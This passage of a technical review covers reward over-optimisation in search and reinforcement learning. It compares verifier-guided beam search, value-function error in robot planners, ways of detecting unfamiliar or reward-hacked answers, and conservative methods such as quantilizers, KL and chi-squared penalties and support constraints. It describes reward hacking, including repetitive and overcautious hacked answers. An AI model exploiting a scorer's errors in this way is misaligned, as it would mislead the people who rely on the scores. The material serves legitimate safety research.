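| Verifier | Solutions (b) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
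|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

With b = 1, beam search is the planner from the previous section that keeps the best of 8 continuations at every step. It beat a single sample at every level, even though its error bound is uninformative. With b = 32, beam search lost at every level, despite generating about eight times as much text.

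The lower rows do not show over-optimisation in the strict sense, since the solve rate of beam search kept rising with b, only more slowly than that of repeated sampling. The measure also favours repeated sampling, because it gives full credit for one correct solution among 32 without requiring the planner to identify it. This is realistic for formal proofs or code with reliable tests. But a planner that must return a single answer has to choose among the 32, and repeated sampling could lose much of its advantage if the verifier making that choice is imperfect.

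In a different test that comes closer to the definition, Yu and colleagues held b at 8 and raised K, so the verifier had to reject a larger share of the candidates at each step. This did not raise the solve rate and in some settings lowered it.

They then looked for the step at which each failed search went wrong, using the outcome verifier with K = 64 and b = 8. They counted a partial solution as valid if the proposer could complete it correctly at least once in 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. Depending on the model and the problems, the verifier discarded a valid partial solution in between 77% and 89% of the failed searches. In the rest, the proposer did not produce a valid partial solution at some step. A lucky completion can make a flawed partial solution count as valid, so these percentages may somewhat overstate how often the verifier caused the failure.

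A further test suggests that the verifier's ranking can be worse than nearly random choice at keeping a valid partial solution, the one task the search needed it for. Instead of keeping the 8 top-ranked candidates, Yu and colleagues drew them at random, with probabilities that rose with the verifier's score. At their most random setting, the top candidate was at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the bottom one, for scores between 0 and 1. This setting kept a valid partial solution more often than the ranking did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.1 on MATH. The test covers individual selection steps and does not measure the effect on the final solve rate.

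These errors occurred within the proposer's support, because the proposer had written every candidate. The outcome verifier was also familiar with this kind of material, having been trained on 100 of the proposer's own solutions to each MATH training problem. Its deficit grew on unfamiliar problems. When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 out of the training data, the deficit on that level at b = 32 rose from 23.9 to 32.8 points. Leaving out Level 4 raised the deficit on that level from 19.3 to 25.8 points. About three quarters of each deficit was therefore present even when the level was included in training. A planner restricted to what its proposer would write can still fail when valid candidates are rare, and Yu and colleagues found that most failed selections occurred in such cases.

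### Value functions in robot control

In robot control, the best measurements so far are of the scorer's error, not the planner's loss. Lin and colleagues measured how far TD-MPC2's value function overestimates the proposer's returns, as reported in the first section. They let the proposer control a simulated robot without the planner for 100 episodes and compared the average return with the value function's estimate. The error was smallest, at 15%, for a hopping robot with a 4-dimensional action, meaning four numbers to choose at each moment. It was 231% for a trotting dog with 36 dimensions. For a humanoid with 61 dimensions, it was 746% on a sliding task and 2,159%, the largest error, on a running task.

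The error grows with the number of dimensions, but dimension is not the whole explanation, because the error differs threefold between the two humanoid tasks, which use the same body. Percentages also exaggerate the error when the true return is close to zero, as it can be for a humanoid that keeps falling over. More worryingly, the estimates on the high-dimensional tasks did not converge towards the true values as training went on.

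Ordinary reinforcement learning can naturally correct such errors. If the value function overrates an action, the policy tries it, receives a lower reward than predicted, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. Lin and colleagues argue that the planner in TD-MPC2 interrupts this process. The planner searches several steps ahead, finds a better option and avoids the overrated action, so the low reward never enters the training data. But the value function is meant to estimate the return when the proposer acts, and the proposer would still choose the overrated action.

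They illustrate this with a small graph of six states, two of which end the episode. The planner knows the rewards and looks one step ahead, but the value function overrates the worse of the two end states. When an episode starts on the left side of the graph, looking ahead is enough to find the better end state, which gives a reward of 10. The planner goes there every time, so it never visits the overrated state and that state's value stays wrong. When an episode starts on the right, the planner relies on the wrong value and goes to the worse end state. A policy that simply followed the value function would have visited the worse state early on and corrected the error.

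Good planning can thus preserve a bad estimate until the planner has to depend on it. Lin and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate over rounds of training and make the planner and the proposer diverge. Their theorem supports this only weakly. It puts an upper limit on the performance gap between the two that grows with past errors, but they acknowledge that the bound is loose, so the actual gap could be much smaller. They also prove that looking H steps ahead reduces the planner's dependence on the value function to at most γ^(H−1) times that of a greedy policy. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, this guarantees a reduction of only 2%.

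Later results on many tasks are consistent with the diagnosis. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, list a score of 196 for TD-MPC2 on humanoid running and 852 for the version by Lin and colleagues, which trains the proposer to stay near the planner's recorded actions. On a difficult balancing task the scores were 102 and 98, so the mismatch cannot be the only obstacle. Boyalakuntla and colleagues point to errors in the value function, which affect which plan the planner executes and therefore which data the value function learns from next. Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026), in *GEM-MPC*, add that recorded plans become outdated as the value function changes, and that replanning with an overconfident value function can replace a useful old plan with a worse one.

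### Gradient search compared with sampling

TD-MPC2 plans by sampling, so its problems do not depend on gradients. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested the theoretical prediction that planners that follow the scorer's gradient are more dangerous than those that sample, and found no evidence of this for his main planner.

The task was to steer a simulated point robot to a series of goals without touching hazards, using a model learned entirely from recorded data. The gradient-based planner, successive convexification, makes a linear approximation of the learned model near the current plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats this up to 40 times. The main version started from a plan found by a small sampling search. Younger compared the gradient-based planner with two sampling planners, MPPI and CEM. Given the same computing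 time, these could draw at least 65,536 action sequences in each of six rounds.

The prediction error for each executed plan is the return the model predicted minus the return the robot received. The table gives the range of these errors across all planners.

| Planning horizon | Predicted minus received return |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 steps | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 steps | 2.41 to 2.56 |

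The gradient-based planner with a sampled start was within the sampling planners' range at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30, a difference that chance could easily explain. Every planner was too optimistic by a similar amount, which was large given that the robot's average return per episode was under 3 in these tests. Younger attributes the shared optimism to the value function, which he trained to estimate the better outcomes in the data instead of the average ones.

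The finding applies only to gradient search that starts from a sampled plan. Without that start, gradient search had the smallest excess at 10 steps but the largest at 20 and 30. The test robot also had only two controls, compared with 61 for the humanoid. Younger built most of his models to limit how sharply their outputs can change, which leaves fewer narrow peaks for a gradient to climb. He also trained the value function without querying actions missing from the data. The comparison was with a very extensive sampling search, and the two planners' optimism would also look the same if both had already exploited the model as far as it allowed.

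Younger's other results are weak evidence that heavy sampling reduced returns at longer horizons. At a horizon of 20 steps, CEM's average return was 2.58 with 512 sequences per round. With 95,040 sequences, it was 0.93 below the gradient-based planner's, which puts CEM's return at 1.41. MPPI's return fell from 2.07 to 1.69 with the same increase in sequences. At 30 steps, MPPI's return fell from 1.59 to 1.13, while CEM's hardly changed. At 10 steps, the extra sequences mostly helped. Each figure for the longer horizons comes from 30 episodes, and Younger reports no test of the declines, so they may be partly due to chance. Still, they are consistent with over-optimisation in a planner that must rely on its model's predictions further into the future.

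## How the limit of reliable scoring is defined

In the experiments described so far, a gold model, a known answer or a measured return exposed the scorer's errors after the search had finished. A planner that is meant to stop in time has to know beforehand which scores it can trust. For an error bound δ, the reliable region is

{ y : |r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ δ }

Nobody can compute this set directly, because the formula contains r*, the quantity the scorer is meant to estimate. Researchers use substitutes, most of which measure how unfamiliar an action is, on the assumption that the scorer is less accurate on unfamiliar actions. A substitute can wrongly accept an action with an inaccurate score or reject one with an accurate score.

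### Probability under the scorer's training data

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let s be the prompt plus the answer so far, a the next token, and β(a|s) the probability that a follows s in the scorer's training data. Dai and colleagues call a token supported if

β(a|s) > 0

and an answer supported if all its tokens are.

The training data rarely contain the same unfinished answer twice, so a model has to estimate β. Dai and colleagues gave one language model two outputs, a score and a next-token distribution, and trained both on the preference data. This requires the text of the scorer's training data but no new labels. Since a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, they counted a token as supported only if its probability exceeded 0.0001.

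The accuracy figures in the first section came from one of three training runs with different random seeds. In each run, Dai and colleagues paired the answers that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. The table shows how often the scorer and the gold model preferred the same answer.

| Run | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Gap in points |
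|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.81 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.31 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.80 |

The scorer did worse on unsupported answers every time, although the gap was nearly twice as wide in the first run as in the second. Its accuracy on supported answers was about the same as on ordinary test pairs. Part of the gap may exist because unsupported answers made up a larger share later in training, when the planner had had longer to find the scorer's mistakes. Comparing supported and unsupported answers from the same stage would help separate the effect of support from the effect of training stage.

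The definition can reject typical answers, because a single rare token, such as an unusual surname or a misspelling, makes an answer unsupported. Suppose the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position. A 500-token answer drawn from β then has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of containing at least one of them. Dai and colleagues also warn that a prompt unlike those in the scorer's data may have no supported answer.

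### Ordinary steps in an unfamiliar plan

Checking tokens one by one can also accept an answer that is very unusual as a whole. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

β(y|x) = β(a₁|x) · β(a₂|x, a₁) · … · β(a_T|x, a₁, …, a_(T−1))

With a threshold of zero, an answer is supported as a whole if and only if each of its tokens is supported, because a product of probabilities is positive exactly when every factor is positive. A threshold above zero breaks this equivalence. For example, if every token has probability 0.3 in one 500-token answer and 0.001 in another, all the tokens in both answers pass a threshold of 0.0001, but the first answer has a total probability of about 10⁻²⁶¹ and the second 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. The second answer resembles nothing in the data, even though ordinary text contains an occasional token with probability 0.001.

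A fixed threshold on the total probability would not work, because the total shrinks with length and is tiny even for typical answers. The average log-probability per token corrects for length. It is −1.2 for the first answer and −6.9 for the second, which makes the second easy to spot. But the average hides isolated faults. If one token in the first answer had a probability of one in a billion, the average would only fall from −1.20 to −1.24.

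A repetitive answer can pass both tests. Once an answer has repeated a sentence several times, a language model usually gives another repetition a high probability, so each token looks ordinary. Yet the scorer's training data may contain no answer that repeats the same sentence 50 times.

Step-by-step search easily produces such plans. Picking the best of 8 continuations is unremarkable at any single step, but after ten steps the whole answer can be one the proposer would almost never write.

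How much this matters depends on the scorer. A reward model that scores a whole answer with one number can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar combination of familiar steps. The robot controllers in the first section instead add up a reward for each step and a final value. If the planner looks three steps ahead and each of these four estimates is within 0.1 of the truth, the total is wrong by at most 0.4, even if no recording contains that sequence of movements. This assumes that the learned model correctly predicts the states in between, and small prediction errors can take the imagined plan into states with no data.

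### Distance in the scorer's features

A neural scorer turns an answer into a list of internal numbers, its features h(y), and computes the score from them. An answer is unfamiliar in this sense if its features are far from those of ordinary answers. With one feature, the natural measure is the number of standard deviations from the mean, |h − μ|/σ. With several uncorrelated features, we can square these numbers, add them and take the square root. Correlated features first have to be rotated into uncorrelated directions, which gives the Mahalanobis distance:

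D(y) = √( (h(y) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(y) − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the features over a set of ordinary answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

For example, suppose the features are an answer's length and its number of headings, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An answer two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.05, because long answers usually have many headings. An equally long answer whose number of headings is two standard deviations below average has a distance of 8.94. The straight-line distance from the mean is 2.83 in both cases.

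The Mahalanobis distance is more than a measure of strangeness if the scorer is linear. Suppose that the score is r̂(y) = θ̂ᵀh(y), a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the true reward is θ*ᵀh(y), with unknown weights θ*. Training uses N preference pairs, and each pair carries information only about the difference d = h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) between the chosen and the rejected answer. Let S be the sum of d·dᵀ over all pairs. A standard result then says that, with high probability,

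(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ S (θ* − θ̂) ≤ B

where B is a constant that depends mainly on the number of features and the desired confidence. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is long in directions in which the pairs hardly differed, because the data say little about those weights.

Now compare an answer with a reference point v, the average features of ordinary answers. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error in the estimated difference between their scores:

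|(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(h(y) − v)| ≤ √B · √( (h(y) − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(y) − v) )

The second square root is a Mahalanobis distance with S in place of Σ. For instance, if the pairs contain 100 times less variation in headings than in length, a step away from v in headings adds ten times as much uncertainty as the same step in length. For a linear scorer, limiting this distance therefore limits the error, as the reliable region requires.

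*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) uses this link to justify a distance based on the proposer's own answers. If both answers in every pair are independent draws from the proposer, their difference has twice the proposer's covariance, so S is about 2N·Σ and the error is at most √(B/2N)·D(y). The paper derives the distance measured from zero and then inserts the reference point, which subtracts the same constant from every score and so does not change which answer the planner prefers.

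The other assumptions are harder to meet. In the experiments, the pairs came from public datasets rather than from the proposer, and the scorer computed its final score with a small neural network rather than a weighted sum. The guarantee also fails when the features omit something that matters. If the features do not encode whether a date is correct, an answer with a false date is the same distance from the mean as the same answer with the right date.

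### Hacked answers as outliers in InfoRM

Miao and colleagues built a scorer, InfoRM, whose features are meant to contain only what is relevant to preferences. A language model first compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers with some random noise. A small network then turns these numbers into a score. Training minimises

preference loss + λ · KL( features of the answer, standard bell curve )

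The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section. The KL term penalises the scorer for the information its features carry about the answer, so training favours discarding information that does not help predict which answer is preferred. This design is called an information bottleneck. The best λ in the reported tests was 0.1.

They estimated μ and Σ from the answers of the proposer, the language model before reinforcement learning. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. An answer counts as an outlier if, under this distribution, less than 1% of answers would lie at least as far from the mean. With 128 features, D² averages 128 and the cut-off is about 168, so a typical answer has a D of about 11.3 and an outlier has a D above about 13.0.

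The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were repetitive, overcautious or off-topic. The hacked answers had much larger distances than the others, and the share of outliers rose sharply late in training. When a planner was trained with a standard scorer, stopping when this share rose produced better answers than a KL penalty did. Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots but don't report the percentage of hacked answers that the test catches.

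The result depends heavily on the choice of features and distance. In a standard reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. In InfoRM's features, the straight-line distances of hacked and normal answers overlapped a lot. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two feature vectors, was close to zero for nearly all answers.

GPT-4 assigned the labels by looking for three visible faults, without checking whether the score was too high, so a fluent, false answer with an inflated score could count as normal. Miao and colleagues also removed the most extreme of the proposer's answers to make the bell-curve assumption more accurate. Because the proposer produced those answers too, the test may flag more than 1% of ordinary answers.

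A single mean and covariance can also misrepresent the data. Suppose a feature clusters around −5 for poems and +5 for proofs, with equal numbers of both and a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 5.1. A typical proof has a distance of about 1, while an answer halfway between the clusters, where there are almost no data, has a distance of 0.

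### Disagreement among several scorers

Training pins down a scorer's ratings near the data and leaves them freer elsewhere. If a designer trains k scorers separately, their ratings should therefore agree on familiar answers and may differ on unfamiliar ones. Their variance measures the disagreement:

u(y) = (1/k) · Σᵢ ( r̂ᵢ(y) − r̄(y) )²

where r̄(y) is the average of the k scores. If four scorers rate an answer 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure needs no labels beyond the original preference pairs, but it multiplies the cost of training and scoring.

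The scores also have to be on the same scale. Adding a constant to all of one scorer's ratings changes neither its Bradley-Terry loss nor its ranking, so two scorers that rank all answers identically can appear to disagree about every one of them. The designer can remove this offset by, for example, subtracting each scorer's average rating from its scores before comparing them.

A more serious problem arises when the scorers agree on a wrong score. If all four rate one of the odd answers in the worked example between 0.97 and 1, the variance is almost zero even though the answer is worthless. Dai and colleagues warn that scorers may consistently overrate the same unfamiliar answers. The four scorers in their comparison shared a pretrained model and a dataset and differed only in their random seed, so they could easily have learned the same misleading pattern, such as a preference for headings.

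### Error in predicting the scorer's features

*From Curiosity to Caution* detects unfamiliar answers with a second network that imitates part of the scorer. The proposer writes answers to a set of prompts, and the second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the output of the scorer's first L layers on them. The prediction error for a new answer is

e(y) = ‖ĝ(y) − h_L(y)‖

where h_L(y) is the actual output of those layers and ĝ(y) the predictor's imitation. The imitation is good on the kinds of answers the predictor saw in training and poor on others. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where engineers use such errors to steer an agent towards unfamiliar situations that are worth exploring. Here a high error is instead a warning.

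The method requires only prompts and access to the scorer's layers. The prompts used to train the scorer would be best, but the paper reports that detection is fairly robust to other choices.

Since the predictor learns from the proposer's answers, it measures how much an answer resembles them. This is a good substitute for resemblance to the scorer's training data only if the proposer's answers are similar to that data. Even then, the predictor can miss the scorer's mistakes on answers that the proposer writes occasionally. In the worked example, 1% of the proposer's answers are odd, so a training set of 10,000 answers contains about 100 odd ones. The predictor may learn to imitate the scorer's features on these answers, and its error would then be low where the score is wrong.

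### Error measured on labelled answers

The most direct approach is to check the scorer against labels that it has not seen:

error rate = wrong ratings / labelled cases

A case may be a single answer whose score differs from its label by more than δ, or a pair of answers that the scorer ranks in the wrong order. Unlike the other definitions, this one doesn't assume that the scorer is less accurate on unfamiliar answers, and the evidence for that assumption is mixed.

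A scorer can still be accurate on data from a new source. *SoliReward* (2025) is a reward model for generated video. When judging physical plausibility and deformation, it was 78.48% accurate on held-out examples from its own dataset and 80.08% accurate on videos from newer generators, such as Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0. Among language scorers, accuracy fell on unfamiliar data for one model and rose for another. Miao and colleagues trained standard reward models on the same preference data from different base models. The one built on Llama2-7B was 73.62% accurate on a familiar test of helpfulness and 64.90% accurate on the unfamiliar RewardBench, while the one built on Qwen2.5-7B was 74.70% and 77.30% accurate. Some tests are easier than others, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

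An error rate describes a group of answers and doesn't identify which ones have wrong scores. It also applies only to answers selected in the same way as the labelled ones. In the worked example, labels on the proposer's answers would give an error rate of about 1%, yet best-of-100 returns an odd answer more than half the time. A designer would have to label the planner's actual choices, and repeat this whenever the search becomes stronger.

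Confirming that an error rate is small also takes many ratings. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 ratings would contain no mistakes about 5% of the time, so 300 correct ratings in a row show only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

### When the definitions conflict

| Definition | What it measures | New labels needed? | Does the true reward enter? | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
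| Support under β | Probability of each token in the scorer's training data | No | No | Rejects a good answer for one rare name |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from ordinary answers in the scorer's features | No | No | Accepts a false date that the features do not register |
| Disagreement | Variance among several scorers | No, but several scorers must be trained | Only through the original training labels | Accepts an answer that all scorers overrate |
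| Feature-prediction error | Unfamiliarity relative to the proposer's samples | No | No | Accepts odd answers that the proposer sometimes writes |
| Measured error rate | Share of wrong ratings in a labelled group | Yes | Yes, as far as the labels reflect it | Understates the errors among answers chosen by a stronger search |

For a linear scorer, distance and disagreement would provide largely the same information. If a designer refitted the scorer many times on fresh comparisons, the variance of the difference between an answer's score and the reference point's score would be roughly proportional to the answer's squared Mahalanobis distance from that point, computed with S. This relationship can fail for neural scorers.

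*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate scorer. The models differed in how strongly training held them near their starting point. Models held more strongly gave answers closer to the centre of the scorer's training data in feature space, but an ensemble of scorers disagreed more about those answers. The strength of the hold had a rank correlation of −1.00 with distance and +1.00 with disagreement, so the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders.

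The paper attributes the disagreement to the low diversity of the conservative models' answers, which clustered in a small region where the scorers happened to differ. Another possible explanation is a poor distance measure. The paper used cosine distance to a single average of training examples, and this type of measure failed to separate hacked answers in InfoRM's features. Perfect rank correlations are also easy to obtain with only a few settings to rank.

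A planner using only the distance would have rated the conservative models' answers as the most reliable, while one using only the disagreement would have rated them as the least reliable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises engineers to monitor several signals, including disagreement among verifiers and high-scoring answers with weak independent validation. When distance and disagreement conflict, independent validation can settle the matter because it provides new evidence about the answer's quality.

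## The case for keeping the planner near the proposer

A designer who cannot tell which answers have wrong scores can still limit how often the planner returns unusual ones. By checking a sample of the proposer's answers, the designer can measure the scorer's average error on those answers, but learns almost nothing about answers the proposer rarely gives. Supporters of keeping the planner near the proposer therefore argue that the planner should return each answer about as often as the proposer does, and that the score should change those frequencies only as far as the measured error allows.

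### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple planner of this kind, the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem using the example of a program that maximises its stock-market winnings and may cause a crash in the process. A quantilizer ranks the proposer's answers by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to the proposer's probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the proposer, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the proposer's support.

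Suppose each answer has a hidden cost c(y), which is never negative and which the score leaves out. The quantilizer gives the answers in the top fraction 1/q times as often as the proposer does, and never gives the rest. So π(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q for every answer. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up gives

E_π[c] = Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π_ref(y)·c(y) = E_ref[c]/q

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times the proposer's, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times the proposer's. The bound holds for any scorer, and the designer doesn't need to know which answers are costly.

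In the worked example, the scorer overrates each odd answer by 1 and does not overrate the others, so it overrates the proposer's answers by 0.01 on average.

| q | Chance of an odd answer | Bound on expected cost | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.784 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.720 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The bound is exact here because the odd answers have the highest scores and so always fall in the top fraction. At q = 0.5 the quantilizer does better than best-of-N, which never exceeds 0.749 for any N. The quantilizer completely excludes the answers worth 0.4 and only doubles the frequency of the odd ones.

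Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal when the designer caps the density ratio at 1/q. The planner gets the highest expected score under this cap by raising the probabilities of the top-scoring answers as far as the cap allows until they add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. The density ratio is also the right thing to limit if the designer knows only the average cost, because the answer with the largest ratio might account for all of it. According to *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, varying q therefore gives every efficient trade-off between the score and the guaranteed cost. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, another LessWrong post, this theorem is more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, which is now routine in training language models. The comment recommends quantilizing when a safe policy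 is easy to specify but the costs are not.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because its density ratio never exceeds N, but its answers score lower on average than a quantilizer's under the same cap. If no two scores are equal, the answer from best-of-10 lies on average at the 91st percentile of the proposer's scores, and the answer from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 lies at the 95th. A higher score need not mean a better answer, and in the worked example the two planners earn almost the same true reward, 0.723 and 0.720.

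MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when the proposer's ordinary actions have extreme values. In repeated games, the probability ratios multiply, as they do in step-by-step search. A planner that quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a whole plan 10 billion times as likely as it was under the proposer, so the designer would have to apply q to complete plans. Extreme values are a problem because the bound only limits expected harm to 1/q times the proposer's own. If the proposer already causes a disaster once in 1,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one in every 10.

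### Penalties on distance

A quantilizer treats all answers above its cut-off alike. A planner with a distance penalty can instead favour an answer more strongly the higher its score is. It maximises

E_π[r̂(y)] − β·D(π, π_ref)

where D measures how far the planner's distribution has moved from the proposer's, and a larger β holds it closer. Engineers who train language models usually use the KL divergence for D. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative for each answer to zero:

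r̂(y) − β·( log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( r̂(y)/β )

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the proposer as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the evidence. On this interpretation, an inflated score counts as strong evidence for a bad answer.

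Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence instead, with the factor of ½ mentioned earlier. The same method gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max( 0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β )

An answer's density ratio now grows in a straight line with its score, and any answer that scores below λ has probability zero.

The difference is large in the worked example. With β = 0.05, the KL solution gives an odd answer a density ratio exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, times that of an answer that scores 0.8. This raises the share of odd answers from 1% to about 52% and lowers the expected true reward to 0.380. The chi-squared solution has λ = 0.705, with density ratios of 1.9 for the answers scored 0.8 and 5.9 for the odd ones. The planner therefore returns an odd answer about 6% of the time, and the expected true reward is 0.753.

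Part of this gap arises because the same β does not constrain the two planners equally. A fairer comparison is at equal expected scores. With β = 0.11, the KL planner matches the chi-squared planner's expected score of 0.81 but still returns an odd answer 11% of the time.

The chi-squared penalty has a theoretical advantage over the KL penalty because χ² limits the scorer's average error under the planner, as shown earlier. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it adds little penalty for an answer that has become 50 times as likely. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the KL solution can miss the best possible guarantee whatever the value of β. But a chi-squared penalty only helps if it is strong enough. At β = 0.002, the chi-squared planner in the worked example returns only odd answers.

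### Sampling from the chi-squared solution

A planner cannot sample directly from the chi-squared solution, because λ depends on the scores of all possible answers. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, estimates λ from a sample and then accepts or rejects new answers at random:

1. Draw N answers from the proposer and score them.
2. Find the value of λ for which max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β) averages 1 over these answers. To do this, start with all the answers and calculate λ. If λ is not below the lowest score still included, drop the answers with that score and calculate λ again.
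3. Compute the largest density ratio that any answer could have, M = (1 − λ)/β, where 1 is the highest possible score.
4. Draw new answers one at a time, up to N of them. Accept each with probability max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)/M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If the planner accepts none of them, draw one more answer and return it regardless of its score.

Suppose the sample in the worked example matches the proposer exactly, and β is 0.05. With all the answers included, λ is 0.604 − 0.05 = 0.554. Because this is above 0.4, the algorithm drops the answers scored 0.4 and recomputes λ as 0.705, which is below 0.8. M is then 5.9. The planner never accepts an answer scored 0.4, accepts one scored 0.8 about 32% of the time, and always accepts an odd answer.

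Although the planner accepts every odd answer it draws, it stops at the first answer it accepts, which is nearly always one scored 0.8. With 500 draws, best-of-N almost always returns an odd answer, while InferenceTimePessimism still does so only about 6% of the time. Extra draws only reduce the probability that the planner has to fall back on step 5, from about 2% at N = 20 to below 0.01% at N = 50.

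The accept-or-reject method needs a manageable number of draws because no density ratio can exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 21 here. With a KL penalty, the limit is exp(1/β), about 485 million, so the method could need an enormous number of draws.

The guarantee uses the coverage C of a comparison policy and the scorer's root-mean-square error ε. Once N exceeds a constant multiple of (1/β)·log(1/(βε)),

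regret ≲ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

The term β·C is the loss from holding the planner back, and ε²/β is the remaining loss from trusting a faulty scorer. They are equal at β = ε/√C, where the bound is of order √(C·ε²). This matches the lower bound for any planner, up to a constant. For a fixed β, the bound also holds at every larger N, so a designer can use as many draws as the budget allows. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic. Performance can still fall as N grows, because a planner that starts out better than the bound can decline towards it.

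In the worked example, the formula recommends β = 0.07, which gives an expected true reward of 0.762. This is higher than best-of-N achieves at its recommended N of 13 (0.702), or even at its truly optimal N (0.749). A designer still needs to know C and ε to compute the recommended β, but the method lets them choose the search budget and the degree of caution separately.

### Forbidding unsupported actions

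Dai and colleagues object to distance penalties because the penalties discourage every move away from the proposer, including moves towards good answers that the scorer's training data cover well. A language model's outputs before reinforcement learning may differ from the text in the preference data, so a limit on distance from the proposer can exclude many answers that the scorer rates reliably and still allow some that it doesn't. They recommend a support constraint, which forbids unsupported tokens but doesn't restrict the choice among the others.

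Their method, BSPO, applies the constraint through the value function. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of adding token a to the unfinished answer s. Dai and colleagues change the usual update of this estimate, known as the Bellman operator, for unsupported tokens:

new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[ Q(s′, a′) ]  if a is supported
new Q(s, a) = Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ)  otherwise

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the answer after adding a, and a′ is the next token under the current policy. Q_min is the value of receiving the lowest possible reward for ever. Each update shrinks the gap between any two value estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the same fixed point from any starting values.

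At the fixed point, unsupported tokens have the value Q_min, and supported tokens have at most their ordinary value. Suppose Q_min is 0 and there is no discounting. After a supported token, the policy picks another supported token worth 0.8 in 90% of cases, and an unsupported token, overrated at 1, in the other 10%. The earlier token's ordinary value is then 0.82, and its constrained value is 0.72. As training makes the unsupported token rarer, the two values approach each other, and both are 0.8 once the policy stops using it. Dai and colleagues prove that the constrained values of supported tokens equal the ordinary ones for any policy that uses only such tokens, and that repeated improvement leads to the best of these policies, as judged by the scorer.

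BSPO was tested by training Alpaca-7B, a language model, against scorers of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with a gold model built on Llama3-8B. BSPO's gold reward kept rising at all three sizes and ended higher than that of the five alternatives, which included a KL penalty and two methods that used four scorers together. Most of the alternatives over-optimised. The number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply in the conventional runs as their gold reward fell, but stayed low with BSPO. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where planners with a KL penalty had begun to decline, which supports the claim that distance from the proposer is a poor guide to where this kind of scorer fails.

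The support constraint also has a weakness, because it does not exclude supported answers that the scorer misjudges. If the scorer in the worked example had learned from the proposer's answers, the odd ones would be supported, and the constraint would let the planner return one every time. Dai and colleagues state that their method addresses errors on unfamiliar answers and assumes a well-trained scorer, but their own scorer also made many mistakes on supported answers. A designer who worries about such errors would still need a penalty on distance or some other limit on the search.

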